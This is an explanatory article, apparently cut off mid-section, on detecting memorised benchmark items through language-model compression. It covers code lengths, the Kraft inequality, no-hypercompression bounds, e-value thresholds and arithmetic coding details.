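# Detecting memorised benchmark items by how well a language model compresses them

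## Benchmark contamination and the idea of measuring it in bits

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test questions, or equivalent text, in a language model's training data. People use benchmark scores to judge how well a model handles questions it has not seen before, so a model trained on the questions can earn a score that does not reflect this ability. One way to look for contamination is to measure how much the model can compress the questions. A language model combined with a standard coding algorithm forms a lossless compressor, a program that shrinks a text and can restore it exactly, and text that the model has memorised shrinks unusually far. The compressed size in bits is therefore evidence about whether the questions were in the training data, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute it without seeing that data.

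### Models, tokens and test items

A language model takes in a piece of text and gives out probabilities for what comes next. It handles text as a sequence of tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary: common words, fragments of rarer words, digits, punctuation marks. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on the token for "Paris" and spreads the remainder thinly over many thousands of others. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, define a model in this way, as a next-token distribution for every possible sequence of tokens. The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

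p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

A chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a token from its probability distribution for the next token and adding it to the text. The same probabilities can score a text that somebody else wrote, and compression relies on this kind of scoring.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. It repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that came next in a large corpus. The longest stage, pretraining, uses raw text and produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes on disk.

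A benchmark is a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark item is one question with its reference answer and any answer options, and the test set is the items that developers should keep out of training. The test set of MATH, a popular benchmark of competition problems, has 5,000 items. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) puts its length at about 1.4 million tokens. That is about one ten-millionth of a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, so a test set can slip in without anyone noticing.

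Contamination occurs because benchmark items appear on the same web that supplies the training corpus. Benchmark makers post items in public repositories, other people copy them into new datasets, and forum users publish solutions. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes verbatim copies from paraphrases, source documents that lack the question-and-answer framing, and later discussion of the benchmark. Verbatim overlap alone is common. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) introduced a search tool, used it to compare 24 widely used benchmarks with three large corpora, and found non-trivial contamination in 12 of the benchmarks.

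Ordinary web pages may not be the main source of contamination. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the full training corpus of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, for problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. The search used a 15-word stretch from the middle of each problem, and 183 of the 346 problems long enough to supply one turned up. Only 8.1% of the 346 turned up in a large collection of general web text, which suggests that most of the copies were in the mathematics-focused data that developers add to improve a model's reasoning.

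Some benchmark makers now withhold most of their items. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), for example, published only 20 from each dataset. Others have stopped using a benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). By November 2026, Qin, Xie and colleagues had found public base models that wrote out complete test items that were not in their input (*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, 2026).

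### Membership, memorisation and inflated scores

People discussing contamination often treat three claims as one: that an item was in the training data, that the model memorised it, and that the benchmark score is higher as a result. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as the following invented item shows.

> A ferry to Tarn Island carries 14 lorries and 23 cars. A lorry pays 36 euros and a car pays 9. How much does the crossing bring in? Answer: 711.

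Suppose a school's website copies this item, a crawler collects the page, and a model trains on the page once, early on, with trillions of tokens still to come. The item is then a member (a text in the training data) rather than a non-member (a text outside it). Yet the finished model may give the ferry question no more probability than it would have without that page, in which case it trained on the item but did not memorise it.

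Now suppose that forty websites carry the item. Given "A ferry to Tarn Island carries", the model continues with "14 lorries and 23 cars", numbers that nobody could guess. The model has memorised the item, meaning that its weights hold information about this particular text beyond what general knowledge of such texts would supply. But a model that can multiply and add would have answered 711 anyway, so memorisation has not changed its score. The score is inflated only if the model takes 711 from the stored text and could not have worked it out. One sign of this would be that the model still answers 711 when somebody changes 23 cars to 24, which makes the right answer 720.

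Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, produced these gaps on purpose by inserting benchmark questions into the training data of small models, up to 144 times each. Four repetitions raised a 774-million-parameter model's accuracy from 49% to 65% when training stopped at the amount of data usually recommended for its size. The advantage shrank as training continued on fresh text, and with enough of it even the effect of 144 repetitions could disappear. They also exposed a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model to benchmark questions four times, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a newer experiment with the same questions, also found forgetting, though 144 repetitions still had a statistically significant effect at the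 end of training. Traces of the questions can remain in a model's probabilities after the accuracy gain has disappeared, so these results don't show that the models kept nothing.

Schaeffer's group found the opposite case, in which the probabilities changed clearly but the score hardly changed. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters on corpora containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With a single copy, almost all the models had a lower prediction error on that test set than the group estimated unlimited training on clean text could achieve. Scores stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies, then rose sharply at around 100. Part of the early drop in error could come from learning the format of MATH problems and solutions rather than memorising individual problems. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the larger ones gained more from the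 same number of copies, so the figure of 10 probably does not apply to big models.

Matches in a corpus are even weaker evidence that a model's score is inflated. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, flagged up to about half of the items in COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, and found no meaningful effect on any model's results. But for the largest model in their study, from Meta's first Llama series, they estimated gains of 18 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 25 on the reasoning benchmark Big Bench Hard. These estimates compare a model's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the unflagged items, so they would be too high if the flagged items happened to be easier.

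A cleaner measurement compares results on the same item with and without exposure. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) makes this comparison using 2,048 new families of programming tasks, each with four options and a right answer that only a private record revealed. One copy of a model was trained on the records for half the tasks and another copy on the records for the other half, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Exposure raised scores by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. An outsider who has only one finished model cannot make this comparison.

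An outsider can hope to show that a model has memorised an item, and therefore that the item was in its training data in identical or near-identical form. But as Cooper and colleagues point out, failure to detect an item is no evidence that it was absent from the training data, because models do not memorise everything they train on and no procedure extracts everything they have memorised.

### Searching the corpus or examining the model

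Investigators who hold the training corpus can search it for the test items. *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models*, a survey by Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), reports that GPT-3's developers looked for runs of 13 words that a test item shared with the training data. Llama 2's developers looked for shared runs of more than 10 tokens and graded each item by how much of it the matches covered, counting under 20% as clean and over 80% as dirty. A long exact match is strong evidence that the item was in the training data. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the internet instead, because exact matching misses altered items and indexing a whole corpus takes a lot of computing. It assumes that a question available online has probably reached at least one model's training data, which is reasonable as a warning about a benchmark but does not show which models saw the question.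 The larger obstacle to searching a corpus is that most developers do not release theirs.

Behavioural tests need access to the model but not to its training corpus. In some, the investigator gives the model the opening of an item and checks whether it reproduces the rest, or hides one answer option and asks the model to supply it. In others, the investigator checks whether the model gives a higher probability to a test set in its published order than to the same items shuffled. Of the 20 detection methods that Deng and colleagues tabulate, five need the training corpus and seven need the model's token probabilities.

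Code length, the number of bits needed to encode a text losslessly, is one of the behavioural tests that use a model's probabilities. It therefore suits models with downloadable weights but cannot be used on a chat service that returns only text. Like every behavioural test, it depends on memorisation having a detectable effect, which can be small. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which the scores of members and non-members became difficult to separate.

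### Surprise in bits, and what else lowers it

Training on a text raises the probability of its tokens, and if the model memorises the text, some of that increase remains after training ends. A good lossless code gives shorter codes to more probable texts, and the ideal code length in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives the text. In the ferry item, a model that was not trained on the text needs about six and a half bits to encode the number 14 if it treats all two-digit numbers as equally likely, while a model that has memorised the item needs almost none. Morris's group use the same idea to define memorisation as the extent to which having the model shortens the encoding of a text, after subtracting what general knowledge explains.

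That subtraction is the hard part, because easy text also compresses well. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measured ideal code lengths on text newly published in July 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen. Under one model, Gemma-4-31B, C++ programs shrank to 3.16% of their original size and English fiction to 9.17%. Code is more repetitive than fiction, which explains this threefold difference better than memorisation does, since both kinds of text were new. Morris and colleagues give a clearer example, the question "What is 2^100?" followed by its 31-digit answer. A model that can do the arithmetic predicts every digit without needing to have stored the answer. Completion tests have the same problem. Anand gave seven models the first 80% of the text of problems from AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition held after all seven had finished training, and they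 reproduced the remainder exactly in 6.2% of cases. AIME problems often end with a stock request such as "Find m+n", which can be all that is left to predict.

A complete test has to allow for how easy an item is to predict before attributing any of its compression to memorisation. The example below applies this test to the ferry item, using made-up figures.

1. Measure the code length of the item under the tested model, the one under suspicion. Say it comes to 70 bits.
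2. Compare that with a baseline, an estimate of what the item would cost a model that had not memorised it. A common choice is the code length under a second model, the reference model. If the reference model needs 118 bits, the tested model has saved 48.
3. Set a threshold for how large a saving counts as suspicious. This takes controls: known non-members that match the item in source, format and length. If one control in a hundred shows a saving of more than 40 bits, a threshold of 40 gives a false-positive rate (the share of non-members that the test wrongly flags) of about 1%, and the ferry item exceeds it.
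4. Pool the results over many items. A saving of 5 bits on one question could easily be chance, but an average saving of 5 bits over several hundred questions, where matched controls average zero, is much harder to put down to luck.

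## Why predictable text has a short code

The ideal code length of a text, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. This formula follows from the scarcity of short codewords, since a code that gives one message a short codeword has to give others longer ones. The average length is shortest when more probable messages get shorter codewords, which is why predictable text has a short code. A related result limits how often a model can save many bits on a single text it did not train on. This result would give an exact contamination test if anyone knew the true probabilities of natural text.

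### Prefix codes and the Kraft inequality

A binary code gives each symbol its own codeword, a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose the symbols A, B, C and D have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. An encoder writes the codewords one after another with no separators, so ACBA becomes 0110100. A reader can decode this string from left to right. The first 0 must be A, because no other codeword starts with 0, and the next three bits, 110, must be C. This works because the code is a prefix code, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, a text on choosing statistical models by how well they compress data, gives a counterexample in which a = 0, b = 10 and c = 01, so the string 010 could mean either ab or ca.

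The codewords of a prefix code share a fixed budget. To see why, put "0." in front of a codeword and treat the result as the start of a binary fraction, whose digits stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. The numbers that start with 0.0 fill the lower half of the range from 0 to 1. Those that start with 0.10 fill the quarter from 1/2 to 3/4. Each extra bit halves the interval, so a codeword of L bits occupies an interval of length 2^−L. Two of these intervals overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other, which never happens in a prefix code. The intervals therefore fit side by side in a range of length 1, and their lengths add up to at most 1:

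Σ 2^−L(x) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. A one-bit codeword uses half the budget and a ten-bit codeword uses about a thousandth. The four codewords above use all of it, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Cutting C to two bits would bring the total to 9/8, so some other codeword would have to be longer. The course text *IT and processes* proves the converse, that any list of lengths within the budget belongs to some prefix code. It also proves that the same budget applies to every code whose joined codewords have only one reading, not only prefix codes.

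Probabilities also add up to 1, so an encoder can divide the budget in proportion to them. A message with probability p then gets a codeword of length L, where 2^−L = p, so L = −log2 p. A message with probability 1/8 gets three bits, and halving a probability adds one bit. When L isn't a whole number, rounding it up keeps the code within budget and adds less than one bit. These additions accumulate if the encoder rounds for every symbol: a symbol with probability 31/32 has an ideal length of 0.046 bits, but its codeword must be at least one bit long. Treating the whole text as a single message avoids most of this waste, and arithmetic coding is a practical way to do it.

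Conversely, any prefix code implies a probability of 2^−L for each message, where L is the length of the message's code in bits. Even an ordinary file compressor therefore contains a prediction of what files look like. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used this principle to generate data with compressors such as gzip.

### Entropy and the cost of a wrong distribution

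Claude Shannon founded information theory with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which uses the same four codewords as an example. Suppose a source produces the symbols independently with these probabilities:

| Symbol | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits | Probability × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 | 0.375 |
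| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 | 0.375 |

The average length is 1.75 bits per symbol, against 2 bits for a code that gives every symbol two. Shannon's source coding theorem implies that no code can do better on this source. The limit is the entropy of the source, the average of its ideal code lengths:

H(P) = Σ P(x) × log2(1/P(x))

For any distribution P, the expected length of a lossless code is at least the entropy H(P), and some prefix code comes within one bit of it. Here every probability is a power of 1/2, so the code's expected length equals H(P). The encoded stream then has equal proportions of 0s and 1s and no pattern that would allow further compression.

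An encoder with the wrong probabilities does worse. Suppose the symbols come from P but the encoder believes Q and assigns lengths of log2(1/Q(x)). The average length is then the cross-entropy of Q with respect to P, which splits into two parts:

Σ P(x) × log2(1/Q(x)) = H(P) + Σ P(x) × log2(P(x)/Q(x))

The added term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written D(P‖Q), which is the average number of extra bits the encoder uses because it relies on Q. Swapping the codewords of A and D raises the average from 1.75 to 2.5 bits, so the divergence is 0.75 bits. A code that gives every symbol two bits would now be shorter on average.

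Shannon's lower bound follows from the fact that the divergence D(P‖Q) is never negative. An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, so the average of log2(Q(x)/P(x)) under P is at most the logarithm of Σ P(x) × Q(x)/P(x), which is the sum of the Q(x). That sum is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and reversing the sign gives D(P‖Q) ≥ 0. For any prefix code, let Q(x) = 2^−L(x). These values sum to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality. The code's expected length is H(P) + D(P‖Q), so it is at least H(P).

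Nobody knows the distribution that produces text, so a code for text has to use a model's estimate of it, and the expected code length is then a cross-entropy. Delétang and colleagues point out that pretraining minimises this same cross-entropy. Each token adds log2(1/p) to the loss, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The sum over a text is the text's ideal code length, so pretraining a model trains it to compress the corpus.

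On new text, a better model can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence, because the entropy depends only on the source. On the training corpus, it can also lower the loss by memorising texts.

### From averages to a single text

Shannon's theorem does not limit how short the code for one particular text can be. An encoder can give any text the codeword 0 and put a 1 in front of every other codeword. The chosen text then takes one bit, every other text takes one bit more than before, and the code still satisfies the Kraft inequality. The Bactra Review's *Stochastic Complexity in Statistical Inquiry* objects to treating a short description as meaningful in itself, because someone who tailors the code to the data can always get down to one bit.

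An encoder can also give short codes to a whole list of texts. Suppose it reserves one thousandth of its total probability for 1,000 benchmark items, divided equally among them. Each item's code is then about 20 bits, however long the item is. About 10 of those bits indicate that the text is on the list, and the other 10 identify the item. The code for every other text grows by about 0.0014 bits. The limit on code lengths would therefore allow a model to memorise a whole benchmark with no noticeable change in how well it compresses everything else.

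A short code is informative when whoever built it had not seen the text. The simplest case is a string of n coin tosses. There are 2^n such strings but fewer than 2^(n−k) codewords more than k bits shorter than n, so a code can shorten less than a fraction 2^−k of the strings by more than k bits. For a saving of more than 20 bits, that is under one in a million. The argument needs a code fixed before the tosses, because someone who has already seen them can design a code that encodes them in one bit, as the *tutorial introduction* notes.

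The no-hypercompression inequality extends this from coin tosses to any source. Let P be the distribution that a text x comes from, and let Q be any other distribution, fixed without knowledge of x. The number of bits that Q saves over P on this text is

log2(1/P(x)) − log2(1/Q(x)) = log2(Q(x)/P(x))

and the chance that this saving is k bits or more is at most 2^−k.

The proof takes a few lines. Saving at least k bits is the same as having a ratio Q(x)/P(x) of at least 2^k. When x comes from P, the average of this ratio is

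Σ P(x) × Q(x)/P(x) = Σ Q(x) ≤ 1

where the sums run over the texts that P can produce. The ratio is never negative. If it reached 2^k more often than 2^−k of the time, those occasions alone would push its average above 1. So it reaches 2^k with probability at most 2^−k. This last step is Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that cannot be negative.

The swapped code satisfies the inequality. It encodes D in one bit, while the right code needs three. Under the inequality, this two-bit saving can occur at most a quarter of the time, and D occurs an eighth of the time.

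According to *IT and processes*, the result was folklore among information theorists until Andrew Barron stated it formally in a doctoral thesis. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) also calls it the competitive optimality of the Shannon-Fano code, which is the code whose lengths are −log2 p rounded up. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) stresses that the result holds for any distribution Q and for text of any length, so a saving of 20 bits is as improbable on a one-line question as on a book.

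### The contamination test this would give

Suppose somebody knew P for benchmark questions, and let Q be the tested model. If the model's training data held neither the item nor anything derived from it, the item had no influence on Q and the inequality applies. The ferry item's saving of 48 bits would then have a probability of at most 2^−48, about one in 280 trillion. With chance this unlikely, it would be reasonable to conclude that the item had influenced the model after all.

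*Hypothesis testing with e-values* puts the rule in general terms.

That 2024 text covers e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. Rejecting the hypothesis whenever an e-value exceeds 1/α keeps the false-positive rate at or below α. The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is an e-value for the hypothesis that the item is a non-member, so we can reject that hypothesis when Q encodes the item in over log2(1/α) fewer bits than P. For a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the saving must be about 6.6 bits.

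Testing many items requires a higher threshold. At 7 bits per item, a benchmark of 1,000 clean items could produce about eight false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 1%, an investigator can divide the 1% among the items, which leaves each with one in 100,000. Dividing by 1,000 adds log2(1,000), or about 10 bits, to the threshold:

| Chance of any false alarm | Bits needed, one item | Bits needed, each of 1,000 items |
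|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 | 14.3 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 29.9 |

The correction grows slowly with the number of tests. The 5,000 problems in the MATH test set would need 12.3 extra bits instead of 10, and checking them against eight models would add three more. The correction is valid even if the items resemble one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

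Savings on independently drawn items also add up. The chance of saving five bits on one question is at most 1 in 32, but the chance of saving a total of 50 bits over ten questions is at most 2^−50. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* notes that this guarantee holds even if the investigator looks at early results before deciding whether to test more, a practice that invalidates many standard tests.

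All these guarantees concern false alarms, not how often the test misses a memorised item. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the inverted ratio, P(x)/Q(x), gives a matching bound on misses, but only for texts sampled from Q, the tested model. Memorised benchmark items are not random samples from that model, so the bound does not cover them.

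### Nobody knows P for natural text

The proof requires the average of Q(x)/P(x) to be at most 1, which holds because the text is drawn from the same P that appears in the ratio. According to Polson and Zantedeschi, a likelihood ratio doesn't count as evidence without a distribution that guarantees this bound on its average. Nobody can supply that distribution for natural text.

Attempts to approximate the entropy of English go back to Shannon, who estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, counting only structure that spans up to about eight letters. That leaves a little over two bits per letter. Language models use much longer patterns. In 2026, Tan, Li and Shen measured a compressed size of 9.17% of the original on new English fiction. That is about 0.73 bits per byte, and an English letter normally takes one byte. But a model's average code length on new text estimates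 a cross-entropy, which is the entropy plus an unknown divergence, so it only puts an upper limit on the entropy.

There may be no true P. Jorma Rissanen, the main originator of the minimum description length principle, warned against assuming that a distribution generated the data. A person wrote the ferry question once, for a purpose, and it is unclear what population of questions it would be a random draw from.

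Putting another model, R, in place of P breaks the guarantee. The saving over R has two parts:

log2(Q(x)/R(x)) = log2(Q(x)/P(x)) + log2(P(x)/R(x))

The inequality limits only the part that compares Q with P. The remainder is the number of extra bits that R uses on this text compared with P, and it has no general limit. For the four-symbol source, suppose R treats the symbols as equally likely and Q is the true distribution, so that Q has memorised nothing. Q still saves an average of a quarter of a bit per symbol, so it typically saves about 100 bits on a text of 400 symbols. Someone who mistook R for the true distribution would put the chance of that saving at 2^−100. A tested model that is better than the reference model can produce the same false alarm on clean benchmark items.

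Allowing for several candidate distributions does not remove the difficulty. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* explains that with the usual ways of combining candidates into one code, the inequality generally holds for only some of them. A construction called the reverse information projection makes it hold for every candidate under mild conditions. But the true distribution still has to be among the candidates, and nobody can write down a set that is sure to include the one behind competition problems or reading passages.

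The bound applies directly to text that somebody generated at random. If a benchmark's maker tosses a coin 64 times and publishes the result alongside the questions, P for that string is exactly 2^−64. A model that encodes it in 24 bits saves 40 bits, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion tries. The questions themselves have no known distribution, so testing them requires a reference model and controls.

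## How an arithmetic coder turns predictions into bits

Arithmetic coding writes a whole text as one binary fraction, and the result is at most two bits longer than the text's ideal code length. The model supplies the probabilities that the coder uses to choose the fraction. Witten, Neal and Cleary (1987), in *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*, trace the basic idea to Elias in the early 1960s and the first practical techniques to Rissanen and Pasco in 1976. Their article included working C programs with the model in a separate module, so a programmer could use a better predictor without changing the coder. This separation is why a language model can now replace a table of letter frequencies.

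Huffman coding, the better-known method at the time, gives each symbol a separate codeword of at least one bit. Witten and colleagues tested both methods on 100,000 characters made by repeating "aaaabaaaac". Their arithmetic coder used 96,736 bits, slightly under one bit per character, and a Huffman program with a similar model used 130,056.

### Encoding three tokens

The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeats three steps for each token of the text:

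1. Run the model on the text so far, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Divide the current interval into one piece per vocabulary token, in a fixed order, with widths proportional to the probabilities.
3. Keep the piece that belongs to the token that actually comes next, and make it the current interval.

In this example, a model gives the three tokens of "Lorries pay more" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The positions of the pieces below are invented, but any fixed order would work.

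| Token | Probability | Part of the current interval | New interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pay | 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.125 |
| more | 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2625 to 0.3625 | 0.1 |

The width of the final interval is the product of the three probabilities, 0.1, which is the probability of the whole text. The text's ideal code length is log2(10), or 3.32 bits.

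The encoder then writes a string of bits that identifies the final interval. As with prefix codes, a string written after "0." covers every binary fraction that starts with it. The encoder picks the shortest string whose fractions all lie inside the interval, so later bits in the file cannot change the message. The four-bit string 0100 covers 0.25 to 0.3125, which starts too early, and 0101 covers 0.3125 to 0.375, which ends too late. The five-bit string 01001 covers 0.28125 to 0.3125 and fits, so the code is 01001.

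Five bits is also the most that a text with probability 0.1 can need. Strings of L bits divide the range from 0 to 1 into blocks of width 2^−L, and an interval at least two blocks wide always contains a whole block. Howard and Vitter, in a later article also titled *Arithmetic Coding for Data Compression*, give the resulting limit for a text of probability p as log2(1/p), rounded down, plus 2. Some texts of the same probability need fewer bits. If "more" came first in the vocabulary order, the final interval would run from 0.25 to 0.35, and the four bits 0100 would be enough. The order of the vocabulary can change the actual length by a bit, while the ideal length stays at 3.32 bits.

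### Decoding by running the model again

The decoder has the same model but not the text. It reads 01001 as the fraction 0.28125, runs the model with no context and divides the range from 0 to 1 as the encoder did. The fraction falls between 0 and 0.5, so the first token is "Lorries". The decoder then runs the model on "Lorries" and divides the range from 0 to 0.5. The fraction falls between 0.25 and 0.375, so the second token is "pay". A third run gives "more".

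The decoder also needs a stopping rule, because it could otherwise go on dividing the interval and reading off tokens forever. Witten and colleagues end each message with a special symbol, and Howard and Vitter note that the encoder can send the message's length instead. Either method adds a few bits.

Decoding is slower than encoding because the decoder must recover each token before it can predict the next. The encoder already has the whole text, so it can obtain the probabilities for many positions in one run of the model. Measuring how well a benchmark item compresses requires only encoding.

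### Why detection seldom runs the coder

Now suppose the model has memorised "Lorries pay more" and gives each token a probability of 0.99. The text then has a probability of 0.97 and an ideal code length of about 0.04 bits. A coder can only write whole bits, so the actual code takes one or two, depending on where the interval falls.

A less confident model that gives each token 0.9 has an ideal length of 0.46 bits, more than ten times as much, but its code also takes one or two bits. Over 500 such texts, the ideal lengths would differ by about 206 bits in total, but the sizes of separately compressed files would show little or none of this difference. Compressing all 500 as a single message would add the overhead only once, but it would give one total instead of a length for each text.

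Computers also store files in whole bytes. Witten and colleagues give the combined overhead as up to 9 bits per message, with two bits to identify the last symbol and up to seven to fill the last byte. Rounding alone could therefore hide or create a saving of 6.6 bits, which is the 1% threshold for a single item when the true distribution is known.

Investigators avoid the problem by adding up log2(1/p) over the tokens without producing a file. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) also estimates compression from the model's loss, without a full encoder. *Llamazip* (Dréano, Molloy and Murphy, 2025) is an exception. It builds a compressor around Meta's LLaMA 3 and uses it to detect training documents. The compressor stores only the tokens that the model fails to predict, which gives a coarser measurement than the ideal length because a correct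 guess made with probability 0.4 is recorded in the same way as one made with 0.999.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, measured how much longer a code becomes when it ignores the model's confidence. They encoded each token by its rank in the model's predictions, using 2 bits for the top-ranked token however confident the model was. On Wikipedia, the rank code used 1.31 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.88 for arithmetic coding with the same model. The difference would be largest for memorised text, because nearly all of its tokens rank first and the rank code uses at least 2 bits for every token.

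### Finite precision

The interval soon becomes too narrow for ordinary computer arithmetic. The ferry item takes 118 bits under the reference model, so its interval has width 2^−118, but a standard 64-bit floating-point number holds only 53 significant binary digits. Practical coders therefore write each bit as soon as it is certain and then stretch the interval.

In the first example, "Lorries" leaves the interval 0 to 0.5, so the first bit must be 0. The encoder writes it and doubles the interval back to the full range. On this scale "pay" takes 0.5 to 0.75, so the next two bits are 1 and 0, and two more doublings restore the full range. "More" then takes 0.1 to 0.9. The interval for the string 01 fits inside that, so the complete code is 01001, as before.

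When a narrow interval straddles one half, the encoder cannot yet write the next bit, because the interval's lower end starts with 0 and its upper end with 1. Witten and colleagues noticed that the next two bits must then be opposites, either 01 or 10. The encoder can therefore stretch the middle of the range immediately, count how often it does this, and write the postponed bits once it knows the first. This keeps the interval wider than a quarter of the range, so the encoder can use ordinary integers. Limited precision added about a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol.

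Rounding the probabilities matters a little more. An integer coder needs whole-number counts, and a token with a count of zero would get no part of the interval, so the coder could not encode it. Yan and colleagues divide 2^24 (about 16.8 million) counts among a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens. They give every token one count and distribute the rest according to the model's probabilities, so no token can take more than 24 bits to encode.

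The coder also uses at least about 0.013 bits per token. The other tokens always hold about 151,000 counts between them, so the coder can't give any token a probability above about 0.991, even when the model's probability is close to 1. This is negligible for ordinary text. But a memorised text of 100 tokens, each with a model probability of 0.9999, has an ideal length of 0.014 bits, and this coder would use about 1.3 bits.

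### Matching probabilities exactly

The decoder has to divide each interval at the same points as the encoder. If they place a boundary differently and the fraction falls between the two positions, the decoder picks the wrong token. That token becomes part of the context for the next prediction, and the decoder usually can't recover the rest of the text.

An encoder and decoder with identical weights can still compute different probabilities. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. Yan and colleagues give an example in 16-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent 2049: (2048 + 1) − 2048 gives 0, while 2048 + (1 − 2048) gives 1. Each prediction involves many long sums, and a graphics processor changes the order of the additions depending on how many positions it handles at once. The encoder handles many positions at once and the decoder handles one,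 so the last digits of their probabilities can differ. Yan's group fixed the order of the additions in every sum and then recovered all their test files byte for byte, provided both sides used the same type of processor.

Matching the encoder's and decoder's probabilities is harder when they run on different machines. In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) used Llama 3.1 to compress 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short pieces of Jane Austen's *Emma* on one MacBook Pro, then tried to decompress them on another with a different chip. With plain arithmetic coding, no file decompressed correctly. They fixed this by rounding the probabilities coarsely and adding helper bits that specify which way the decoder should round. At a setting tolerant enough to recover every file, Wikipedia articles took 20.9% of their original size instead of 7.0%.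 *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes restarting the interval periodically to limit how far small mismatches accumulate.

None of this affects a measurement of ideal length, which involves no decoder. If a token's probability is 0.50 on one machine and 0.51 on another, the measured lengths differ by only about 0.03 bits.

### Compression rates with and without the weights

The decoder also needs a copy of the model, and compression results depend heavily on whether the compressed size includes the model. In 2023 Delétang and colleagues reported results both ways. Their raw compression rate is the compressed size divided by the original size, and their adjusted rate adds the model's size to the compressed size before dividing. Their main text was enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 English Wikipedia download, which they cut into 2,048-byte pieces.

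| Compressor | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, whole file | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

For a model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each, the adjustment adds 14 gigabytes, which is 1,400% of a one-gigabyte file. For gzip, it adds a few kilobytes at most. The small transformer had the best adjusted rate of the four, though Delétang's group had trained it on the first tenth of enwik9. They estimated that a large model would have to compress terabytes of text before its own size stopped dominating the adjusted rate.

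Later work mostly reports raw rates, which don't count the model's weights. Yan and colleagues measured 0.88 bits per byte, about 11% of the original size, with a model of half a billion parameters. They left out its weights because the same weights are used for every file, but they would count weights fitted to a particular file. When they fine-tuned a small model on the file they wanted to compress, the share of tokens that it ranked first rose from 47.7% to 55.3%. They excluded that version from their comparison because the extra weights were specific to that file.

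A contaminated model breaks this rule without anyone noticing. Training fitted its weights partly to the benchmark items, but the raw rate leaves out the weights, as if they held nothing specific to those items. The weights store information about a memorised item that the compressed file would otherwise have to contain, so the item seems to compress better than it really does.

Adler and Tang's results suggest that Llama 3.1 has probably memorised long stretches of *Emma*. Llama compressed Wikipedia articles to 7.0% of their size and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 compressed them to 8.2%, so Llama needed 15% fewer bits. On the full text of *Emma*, Llama reached 6.1% and Qwen2.5 reached 11.8%, so Llama needed 49% fewer. The novel isn't unusually repetitive, since cmix, a strong compressor without a pretrained language model, did slightly worse on it than on the articles. Better general knowledge of nineteenth-century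 prose could explain part of Llama's advantage on the novel, and so could the higher precision at which Adler and Tang stored its weights.

### What two-part and prequential codes charge

Delétang's adjusted rate is a two-part code, which first describes a model and then the data with that model's help. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) defines its length as the minimum, over all settings θ of the weights, of

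L(θ) + log2(1/Q_θ(data))

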